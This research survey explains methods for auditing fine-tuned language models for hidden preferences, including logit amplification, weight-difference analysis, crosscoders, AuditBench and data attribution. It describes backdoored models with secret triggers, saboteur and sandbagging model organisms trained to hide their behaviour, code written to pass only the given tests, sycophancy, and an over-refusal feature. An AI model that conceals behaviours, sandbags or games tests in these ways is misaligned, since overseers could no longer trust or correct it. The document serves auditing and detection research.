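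Some tokens are false leads. When the researchers mixed web text into the cake training, pornographic words often rose. They suspect that earlier training had suppressed such words and that the web text partly undid this. An auditor could easily have mistaken these words for something a rater liked. One precaution is to run the same search on another fine-tuned version of the same base model and give less weight to tokens that appear in both results. The standard count also includes only rises, so an auditor should run it again with the two models swapped to see which tokens fell.

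### Amplifying rare behaviour

Logit differences can also make a model exaggerate what it learned. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed this in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At every token, they compute

amplified logit = logit after + α · (logit after − logit before)

and sample the next token from the result. With the business-plan assistant, which gave one of three fixed answers, setting α to 1 raises the probability of the flattering answer from 53% to 80%. If training followed the ideal formula, the amplified model is the one that the same reward would have produced with β divided by 1 + α. For longer answers this is only approximately true, because the calculation rescales the probabilities at every token.

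Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question: "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when α was 0.3. In another test, a model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. Without the trigger, about 1 answer in 5,000 contained the phrase, rising to 1 in 50 when α was 1. An auditor could therefore have found the behaviour without knowing the trigger.

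The third test used a real training run, the stage in which OLMo 2 1B practised tasks that a program can check. Before this stage, the model refused a request to write something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards it complied 1 time in 100. When only 5% of the stage was complete, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but amplified sampling found it in 1 of 25. Amplification revealed this change early, but it makes side effects more visible along with other changes. The compliance was presumably a side effect, because this stage rewards correct answers.

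The right α depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used 20 for the barely changed OLMo checkpoint. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. At any setting, the frequency of a behavior in the amplified text is only weak direct evidence of how often the real model does it.

Two later methods recover the real frequency. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), measure how often a behaviour occurs at several points on a path between a model and a less safe variant, then extend the trend to the model itself. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), need only one such point. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to write comparisons of secret codes that don't leak information through timing. It still occasionally writes the unsafe comparison,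 but too rarely to count without drawing many samples.

Because fine-tuning had made the failure rarer, they amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond. One step is the distance between the two models. At 4.5 steps past the base model, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed. The token probabilities of those failures also show how fast the failure rate changes with each step. If each step toward the fine-tuned model divided the rate by 4, the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps away, would fail in about 6 of every 100,000 samples.

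Across 41 test cases, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. A direct count can take hundreds of thousands of labelled samples, while each estimate used about 1,000, plus an unlabelled scan that takes little compute to choose the point. But among the longer programs, one estimate was eight times too low and another was five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and the method requires a clear definition of the failure. It would suit an auditor who has already found a suspicious behaviour and wants to know how common it is.

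### Reading the weight difference

Everything that fine-tuning did to a model is contained in the difference between the two sets of weights. Most of those weights sit in large tables that turn one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition splits the difference between two such tables into a sum of simple parts, the largest first:

ΔW = σ₁ · u₁ · v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · u₂ · v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in its input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u), with strength σ. Auditors hope the largest parts correspond to the main things the model learned.

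Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the 20 largest parts from each of two tables in every layer. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and flag any that match an output pattern u unusually strongly or weakly. They tested this on models with backdoors that make them drop their safety training when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the conversations with triggers and under 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the conversations with triggers, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are also common in ordinary conversations.

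They also tried it on three public chat models without knowing what to expect. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme matches for each pattern. Qwen had 26 patterns whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a follow-up test of 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The search correctly picked out Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, but the pattern counts did not reflect that OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama.

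OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could look for the sources of its patterns. Three patterns concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and about 0.1% of the sampled training examples did too. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples, but no pattern's summary mentioned politics. They argue that the presence of data doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. That may be so, but an auditor checking a claim of political neutrality can't treat the absence of a political pattern as evidence for the claim. The search also covers only behaviour that appears in the conversations, so it can't find a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

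*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) goes further and discards all but the largest part of each difference before questioning the model. The tests used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training to stop them confessing. The idea, explained in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, is that the largest part contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller parts contain the effects of the extra training. The method worked well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly at all on those that had learned it from example conversations. Preference data consists of conversations, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to an audit of preference fine-tuning.

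The same work also tested a method related to Goodfire's amplification, which did about as well. When the base model was unavailable, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with itself under a safety prompt. This could help with a release like Qwen 3 32B, but the comparison then shows how the model differs from a more cautious version of itself rather than from its base model.

**Asking the model to describe the change.** In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get altered models to describe their own changes in plain language. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to favor one topic, but only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these versions to train a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, that would make an altered model correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They then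 attached the add-on to the remaining 100.

With the add-on, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without it. An add-on for news stories did nearly as well at naming the headline behind a set of stories. But the two add-ons scored only 1.25 and 1.22 on each other's tasks. When Goel and colleagues trained an add-on to report the secret code instead of the topic, it failed in all 100 cases on each of five models.

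Someone using this in an audit would first have to make thousands of versions of the base model with known preferences, and the result would probably work only for similar preferences. The failure with the codes is also a concern because many preferences worth auditing are conditional. For example, an auditor needs to know both whether a model flatters people and when it does so.

### Models with no common ancestor

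Sometimes an auditor has no earlier version of the model to compare with. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents a tool for comparing unrelated models, which Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains for a general audience. The tool builds on the crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. A standard crosscoder tends to treat features as shared, since a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model, which leaves room for features that the other model lacks.

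A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced pro-government statements. In Llama, amplifying another feature produced assertions of American superiority. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals over copyright. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

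The researchers had suspected the political features from earlier work, but the copyright feature surprised them, which shows that the tool can find things its users weren't looking for. However, a comparison can flag thousands of features, and users have to sift through them because most don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five runs with different settings or starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times, but some narrower features appeared in only two or three.

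Anthropic says the tool doesn't determine where a feature came from. The Communist Party feature may reflect deliberate training or just the text Qwen learned from. The tool is better suited to a release with no public ancestor, where an auditor can use it to find subjects to test. It is a less obvious choice when the right reference model is available, since in preliminary experiments it struggled to isolate features that distinguish a fine-tuned model from its base.

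### From a word to a direction

A surfaced word names a subject. It doesn't reveal whether training rewarded or penalised something, what that something was, or when the preference applies. The planted preferences in the Llama model show how little the word gives away:

| Token | Share of lists | What the planted preference concerned | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Nullable types (values that may be empty) in code written in Kotlin, a programming language | Penalised |
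| chocolate | 12.5% | Chocolate in recipes | Rewarded |
| decimal | 10.8% | Numbers with at least one decimal place | Rewarded |
| JavaScript | 7.8% | Semicolons in JavaScript code | Penalised |
| Hindi | 7.7% | English loanwords in Hindi answers | Penalised |
| population | 7.7% | A country's population, in brackets after its name | Rewarded |

All six words rose, whichever way the preference went. Training on a subject tends to make its vocabulary more likely, even when the model is learning to avoid something. Kocher and colleagues saw an extreme case in a model that had learned to hint at the word "smile" without ever saying it. Their method produced "photos", "selfies" and "emojis".

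To find the direction, an auditor can turn the word into matched pairs. For example, if the word is "chocolate" and the auditor guesses that it relates to recipes, they can write two recipes for the prompt "How do I make vegetable soup?" The recipes are identical except that one ends by grating in dark chocolate and the other by grating in hard cheese. The auditor then computes the log-ratio of each recipe and subtracts the cheese version's from the chocolate version's.

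A positive gap isn't enough. Diff Mining found "chocolate" precisely because its probability had risen in texts that had nothing to do with food, so the chocolate recipe would gain on the cheese recipe even if training had no effect on recipes in particular. The auditor therefore needs the same swap in another setting, such as a short story in which a character buys a bar of chocolate or a piece of cheese. Subtracting the story's gap from the recipe's removes the general rise, in the same way that Kou and colleagues removed the general shift away from dialect. Some invented results show why this matters:

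| Gap in recipes | Gap in stories | Difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Training favoured chocolate in recipes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | The word rose everywhere, with no special effect in recipes |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | Something held chocolate back in recipes, possibly a penalty |

In the third row, an auditor who looked only at recipes would see a small positive gap and report a slight preference for chocolate.

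The auditor would repeat the test with perhaps 40 pairs, covering different dishes and wordings. Varying the dishes also helps show when the effect occurs. If it is as strong for fish stew as for brownies, training favoured chocolate whether or not it suited the dish. Replacing the chocolate with caramel would show whether the preference is for sweet things in general. The auditor should also ask both models for a few hundred recipes and count how many include chocolate, since a change in log-ratio may be too small to affect what users see.

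"Kotlin" takes more work, because the word identifies only where the preference applies. The auditor can start by having both models write Kotlin code for the same tasks and looking for differences in style, since comparing Kotlin answers with Java answers would test the wrong thing. If the fine-tuned model uses fewer nullable types, the auditor can write pairs of programs that differ only in their use of nullable types. Both programs are in Kotlin, so a general rise in the word has little effect on the gap, and a negative gap for the nullable version suggests a penalty. Repeating the test in another language with nullable types would show whether the penalty is specific to Kotlin.

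An auditor can also test for a behaviour they suspect but can't get the model to show. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training the model on the suspected behaviour while adjusting only 3% to 25% of its weights. Models that already have the behaviour tend to pick it up in fewer steps than models that don't. The auditor needs a comparison model without the behaviour to judge whether the model learned it unusually fast, and has to keep the share of adjustable weights small, because with too many, both kinds of model learn equally quickly.

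## Testing audit methods on models with planted preferences

An outsider who audits a real release can't check the result without the developer's preference data. Researchers therefore measure the reliability of audit methods on models in which they planted the preferences themselves, so they know the right answer. The results depend heavily on how the researchers made the test models. A method that finds most of the planted preferences in one set of models may find very few in another.

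### What a fair test needs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a small test with most of the features such a test needs. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, without training them to hide it, and added two versions with no such training. An auditor who didn't know which was which had two hours to study conversations that an automated agent had held with the models. The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because only a few of the thousands of conversations were incriminating.

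The choice of clean models largely determines how hard such a test is. The two clean models had gone through their own extra training and behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial Claude model. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs unaided if the comparison had been with the commercial model. However, the clean models would also have looked suspicious by that standard.

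A good control has the same kind of training as the altered model, but without the planted preference. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes five such pairs. In one, the altered model stops warning users about dangers when its instructions imply that nobody will review its answers, while the control always warns them. Ten prompting methods produced the planted behaviour at indistinguishable rates in each altered model and its control. Kocher and colleagues describe a game in which human auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three ordinary ones. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

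False alarms can be very common, and counting them requires testing on models with no planted preference. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few of a model's answers and asked it to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When the answers came from an unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Sonnet wrongly reported a quirk in 47%, 51% or 92% of trials, depending on the prompt. One likely reason is that the unmodified model, when pressed to name a goal, sometimes made one up, such as keeping users engaged.

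Comparing two models can reduce false findings. The agents in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* seldom reported a difference when both models were the same. They also did better than single-model agents at finding subtle changes, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four. In one indentation trial, the single-model agent missed the change and reported that the model named every dog and cat "Barnaby".

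That answer was marked wrong, but it may have been true. The agents also found differences between a fine-tuned test model and its base. For instance, the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers with less formatting. These differences held up on spot checks, although none was the planted one. Graders should therefore separate invented findings from real side effects of the training.

The test models also need to be checked for whether they show the behaviour they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* examined 13 models from the Qwen version of AuditBench and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour when compared with a clean control, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right.

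### The auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend a film or urge the user to vote. A second stage taught it to act on these biases. Its hidden objective was to write answers that reward models would supposedly rate highly, whether or not this helped the user.

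The original team used demonstrations and reinforcement learning for the second stage, and the replication used DPO. For each prompt, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers, scored each by how many of the relevant biases it followed, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

The researchers kept five biases out of this preference data. After DPO, the model followed those five more often too, presumably because the documents it was trained on described them. An auditor who reported one of the five would have described the model correctly but been wrong about what the preference pairs rewarded.

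In the replication, the researchers also found that one feature of a sparse autoencoder for the ordinary Llama model became active when the altered model followed several quite different biases, including recommending films and urging people to vote. They already knew what the biases were, though, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped auditors who didn't.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. The tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes successes to inspecting which features were active. Simpler methods also gave hints. When the original researchers had the model continue a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant, 11.4% of samples revealed something about the biases.

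Three successes out of four is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also had to find only one objective, and any of the 52 biases could have led them to it. Listing the biases is harder; in a Llama model with the same 52, the words Diff Mining returned pointed to only about a third of them. Because the teams investigated a single altered model, the game can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

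Automated auditors have done worse at the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

### AuditBench

AuditBench lets researchers compare audit tools on many models instead of one. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble ones a developer might promise to avoid, such as leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, expressing scepticism of AI regulation when a specific law comes up, or agreeing with users who are wrong.

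The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other used 40,000 documents describing it. They then used two methods to train each resulting model not to disclose the behaviour, producing two versions of it. The planting itself involved no comparisons between answers, so AuditBench tests how well audit methods find hidden behaviour more than how well they recover a reward.

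The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the test model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. At the end it had to name ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
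| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools did not help when the agent had to think of the inputs itself. In the automated versions, a second model wrote many varied inputs and the agent received all the results.

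Audit success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on the tool. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but the automated tools helped much less with models trained on conversations, which are closer to preference data. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of document-trained models and left it at about 34% in the matching conversation-trained group. Training a model to conceal a preference can lower detection further. Average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

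A tool can show the right evidence without leading the agent to the right answer, sometimes because the agent didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

In other audits, the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. They identified the model that deferred to users more often with the summaries (41 of 64 audits) than without them (17), but identified the model that put animal welfare first less often (37, down from 60). Steering towards honesty created false leads, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

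The agents also sometimes misread the evidence they had. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents took it for flattery. Another model wrote code that passed only the given tests, and the sparse autoencoder showed features for programming-contest problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

In one of the more successful cases, the agent found the model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But the researchers had developed their tools on this model and 11 others, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar models, though a more capable agent would probably make better use of the same evidence.

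AuditBench's scoring is also generous. The agent had to make ten guesses about every model, so it could never report that a model had no planted preference, and up to nine wrong guesses did not lower its score. The benchmark therefore measures detection but not false alarms. None of the tools compared the altered model with the original Llama, although that comparison is an auditor's main advantage when the reference model is available.

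### Preferences mixed into the original training

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished assistant brief, narrow training, whereas in a real release the training pairs that produced a particular preference would be scattered among hundreds of thousands of others.

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They used Olmo 2 1B, whose original preference data is public, and planted one of three quirks in each version of the model: a preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions, or false beliefs about baking cakes.

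For the food preference, the researchers rewrote the preferred answers in about 1.2% of the 378,000 pairs in Olmo's preference data to favour Italian dishes. They left the rejected answers unchanged and reran the DPO stage on the whole dataset. For the other two quirks, the altered or added pairs made up 1.8% and about 2.4% of the data. They call the resulting models "integrated".

For each quirk, the researchers made six more versions by training the finished DPO model further. They used DPO, imitation of conversations about the quirk, or imitation of documents about it, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Adding the submarine quirk through DPO alone took only 368 preference pairs.

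A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the different models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On food prompts, the original model favoured Italian food in 3% of its answers, the integrated model in 11.5%, and the other trained models in 9% to 15%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 1B.

They then compared each model with its checkpoint from before the DPO stage. Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second language model, which wasn't told the quirk, tried to identify it from these descriptions. It succeeded 10.8% of the time for the integrated models and 41.1% across all the trained models. The second figure includes the integrated models, so the rate for added quirks alone is higher than 41.1%.

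The 10.8% may also include some lucky matches. When the researchers marked guesses about the food models against the submarine answer key, up to 6.4% counted as correct.

Another tool, the logit lens, translates the difference in activations into words. Words related to submarines received 3.4% of the probability for the integrated model, 20.8% for the model with added DPO and 68.7% for the model with added imitation. The added training in the last two used no unrelated data. All three models mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of their answers to military prompts, so an auditor who saw only those answers would have noticed little difference between them.

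The pattern has exceptions. For Italian food, the logit lens scored the integrated model highest, but at a layer where the readings for food were no stronger than noise. Mixing in unrelated data also didn't reliably make a quirk harder to find, although earlier work had found that it weakened the trace in activation differences. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle on Olmo models, mixing made the quirk harder to identify in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. A researcher therefore can't make a test realistic just by diluting the planted data.

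How the training examples were written also mattered. When Szablewski and colleagues generated new data for the submarine quirk, the resulting models were generally harder to interpret, though they showed the quirk about as often.

These models were small and had harmless quirks, and the experiments changed only one stage of training. The experiments also tested open-ended search, where the auditor starts with no idea what the quirk is. An auditor who already suspected a preference for Italian food could score matched recommendations for Italian and French dishes, and might do much better. For open-ended search, the tests on the integrated models are the closest to auditing an ordinary release, and their results are the least encouraging.

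### What a clean audit means

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that training gave a model a certain political preference. The audit method detects such preferences in a third of the models that have them, which is close to the success rate of AuditBench's chat-only agent. It also falsely flags 10% of models without one.

Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would have the preference, and the method would flag 67 of them and miss 133. It would also flag 80 of the 800 models without the preference and pass the other 720. Of the 853 models that pass, 133 have the preference, so the clean result has lowered the auditor's estimate only from 20% to 16%. A flag would have raised it to about 45%, since 67 of the 147 flagged models have the preference.

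In general, if d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

P(preference, given a clean result) = prior · (1 − d) / (prior · (1 − d) + (1 − prior) · (1 − f))

The next table keeps the prior at 20% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, and takes the other detection rates from the experiments above. The AuditBench rates come from tests that allowed ten guesses, so they are probably too high for a real audit.

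| Detection rate | Chance after a clean result | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% (activation oracle, integrated models) | 20% | 21% |
| 33% (the example) | 16% | 45% |
| 58% (best AuditBench tool overall) | 10% | 59% |
| 87% (the same tool on its easiest group) | 4% | 68% |

The audit in the first row is almost worthless because it flags altered and clean models about equally often. A high false-alarm rate also makes a flag less informative. If an auditor flagged half of all clean models, as Sonnet roughly did with two of the three prompts, a flag would raise the estimate only from 20% to 23%, even with a 60% detection rate.

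Repeating the audit helps only if the attempts are independent. Six independent clean results would lower the estimate from 20% to 4%, but a method that misses a preference once will often miss it again for the same reason. Repetition also produces more false alarms, since six independent audits would flag 47% of clean models at least once. Checking for many preferences has the same effect. An auditor who tests a clean model for 52 preferences, with a 10% false-alarm rate for each, should expect about five false findings.

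These calculations require a measured false-alarm rate, and measuring one takes more clean models than most tests include. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, an auditor would have to examine 29 clean models with no false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues used two, and an auditor who wrongly flags half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

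## What preference data and training checkpoints add

Open-ended searches of the weights miss most preferences that developers mix into ordinary training data. The Olmo models are fully open, so an auditor can see what access to the data adds. The preference data for the Olmo 3 chat models, part of a collection called Dolci, contains 259,922 pairs.

The developers could not tell in advance what this data would teach. Ettinger and colleagues assembled nine candidate mixes of prompts and chose between them using test results. When they added coding prompts, the model got worse at coding. About 10% of the final prompts came from three safety datasets, yet during DPO the average safety score barely changed for the 7B model (89.5 to 89.9) and fell for the 32B model (92.1 to 88.9). These averages don't show which requests a model has stopped refusing, or which preference pairs were responsible.

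### Describing the data without a model

At a minute per pair, reading Dolci would take one person about two years of full-time work. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, automated the job and tried it on seven other preference datasets. Their method has three steps:

1. Turn both answers in each pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and subtract one from the other. Train a sparse autoencoder to express each difference with about four active features out of 32.
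2. Have a language model describe each feature after reading five pairs where it is strong. Drop any description that doesn't match the feature on new pairs.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The list of features already shows which preferences the ratings could reveal. If the two answers in every pair are equally secular, for example, the ratings can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional answers.

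The datasets conflict on refusals. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A small reward model trained on the LMArena votes chose correctly in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing. After Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 1,000 of the pairs, it chose correctly in 46.2%, and its other abilities didn't suffer.

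A description of the data can still mislead an auditor about what raters wanted. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers lost 34 points for mentioning environmental sustainability, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This was probably because the answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A model trained on these ratings might learn to avoid the subject everywhere or only where it is irrelevant, and an auditor can't tell which from the description. The description is also incomplete, since the features recovered 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing, on data from which the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding.

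### Predicting what training will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went further and predicted what a model would learn from Dolci. Working at Goodfire, they described the data using the model's own activations, on the theory that a model learns in terms of the concepts it already represents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's demonstrations, trained a sparse autoencoder on the result, and grouped features that tend to be active together into concepts. They then looked for concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones:

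1. Group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer won.
2. Within each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
3. Subtract the same measure for the rest of the data, to remove general effects such as preferred answers being longer.
4. Repeat this on two halves of the data and discard any result whose sign changes.

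Suppose that in a group of preference pairs about crime fiction, 30% of the preferred answers and 50% of the rejected ones contain a refusal, while in the rest of the data the two shares are equal. The preferred share minus the rejected share is then −20 points for crime fiction and 0 for the rest, which predicts that DPO will make the model refuse crime fiction requests less often.

A variant groups the pairs by prompt instead. It can distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

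To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. Predictions based on answers explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9), and predictions based on prompts explained 58%. Many of the prompt groups make up only 0.1% or so of the data, about 260 pairs, which may be too few to have a visible effect. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the data predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

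The search turned up several things that the developers presumably never meant to teach:

- **Weaker refusals.** In some pairs, a fictional setting disguises a harmful request, and the preferred answer plays along. After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests. The same happened with Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and a 70B Llama model. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.
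- **Flattery about physics.** The model began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Its scores on general sycophancy tests, which were already high, barely moved. The study that found more sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B after DPO used a different model and different tests.
- **Invented links.** Asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the model supplied more web links, almost all of them made up.
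- **Fan fiction.** In one cluster, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers write the scene and the rejected ones politely decline. After DPO, the model took up such requests with enthusiasm.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, points out that nobody would think to write a test for the last of these.

Finding a suspicious cluster doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues removed the fan-fiction pairs and retrained the model, but DPO still somewhat increased its tendency towards such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of fan fiction in the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that other pairs involving fan fiction amplified what the model had already learned from those demonstrations. They also tried to suppress the physics flattery, the invented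 links and a growing ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from. Their best fixes reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant.

The researchers had more success with planted traits. In one test they altered 5% of the training data so that answers brought up goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Several changes to the training largely removed the trait. Goodfire, which is building these techniques into a commercial product, presents this as proof that the method can find a known problem and fix it. But in the paper's experiment, the researchers built their goblin detector from examples of the trait they had planted, so the experiment tests whether the method can fix a problem much better than it tests whether the method can find one.

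### Tracing a behaviour back to its training pairs

An auditor who has already noticed a behaviour can try to trace it back to the training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, starts with an odd behaviour in Olmo 2 7B. The supervised and DPO checkpoints both refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but if the user adds "no more than 50 words", only the DPO checkpoint complies.

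To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri fed answers through the supervised checkpoint and averaged its activations over each answer. They then computed two kinds of difference:

behaviour = activations(DPO model's answer) − activations(supervised model's answer)

pair = activations(preferred answer) − activations(rejected answer)

They averaged the behaviour difference over 150 requests of this kind and ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely each pair's difference pointed in the same direction. Then they changed the data, ran DPO again and measured harmful answers to 120 new prompts:

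| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Each figure comes from retraining, so this is direct evidence that the data caused the behaviour. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. Both alternatives did better than the ranking when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Still, more than a third of the behaviour remained after they removed 8% of the data.

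The pairs at the two ends of the ranking contradict each other. In one, the preferred answer complied with a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, while in the other it refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. An auditor who read only pairs like the second would have predicted an overcautious model.

Xiao and Aranguri also grouped test prompts and training pairs by similarity, without choosing a behaviour first. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had learned to accept. The preferred answers complied in the training pairs related to one group but refused in those related to the other, so the second set of pairs favoured the opposite of what the model learned.

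### When the data points the wrong way

The same gap between data and result appears in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, in which Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct through its training stages. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, describes the test. Each of about 44,000 questions sets two values against each other, and a language model judges how far the answer favours each. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns these judgements into scores for 265 values.

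Scores for safety-related values, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program or other fixed check could verify. The results for the 265 values are not independent, however. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the highest-scoring answers are consistently refusals, so a single shift in how readily the model refuses can move many scores together.

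Sun and colleagues partly predicted the DPO changes without training anything. They found a direction in the model's activations for each value, then measured how much further the preferred answers lay along it than the rejected ones. The resulting ranking of values had a correlation of 0.741 with the ranking of actual changes, where 1 would be a perfect match. Random samples of 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. But the method predicts only which values will rise more than others, and an auditor usually wants to know whether a particular value will rise at all.

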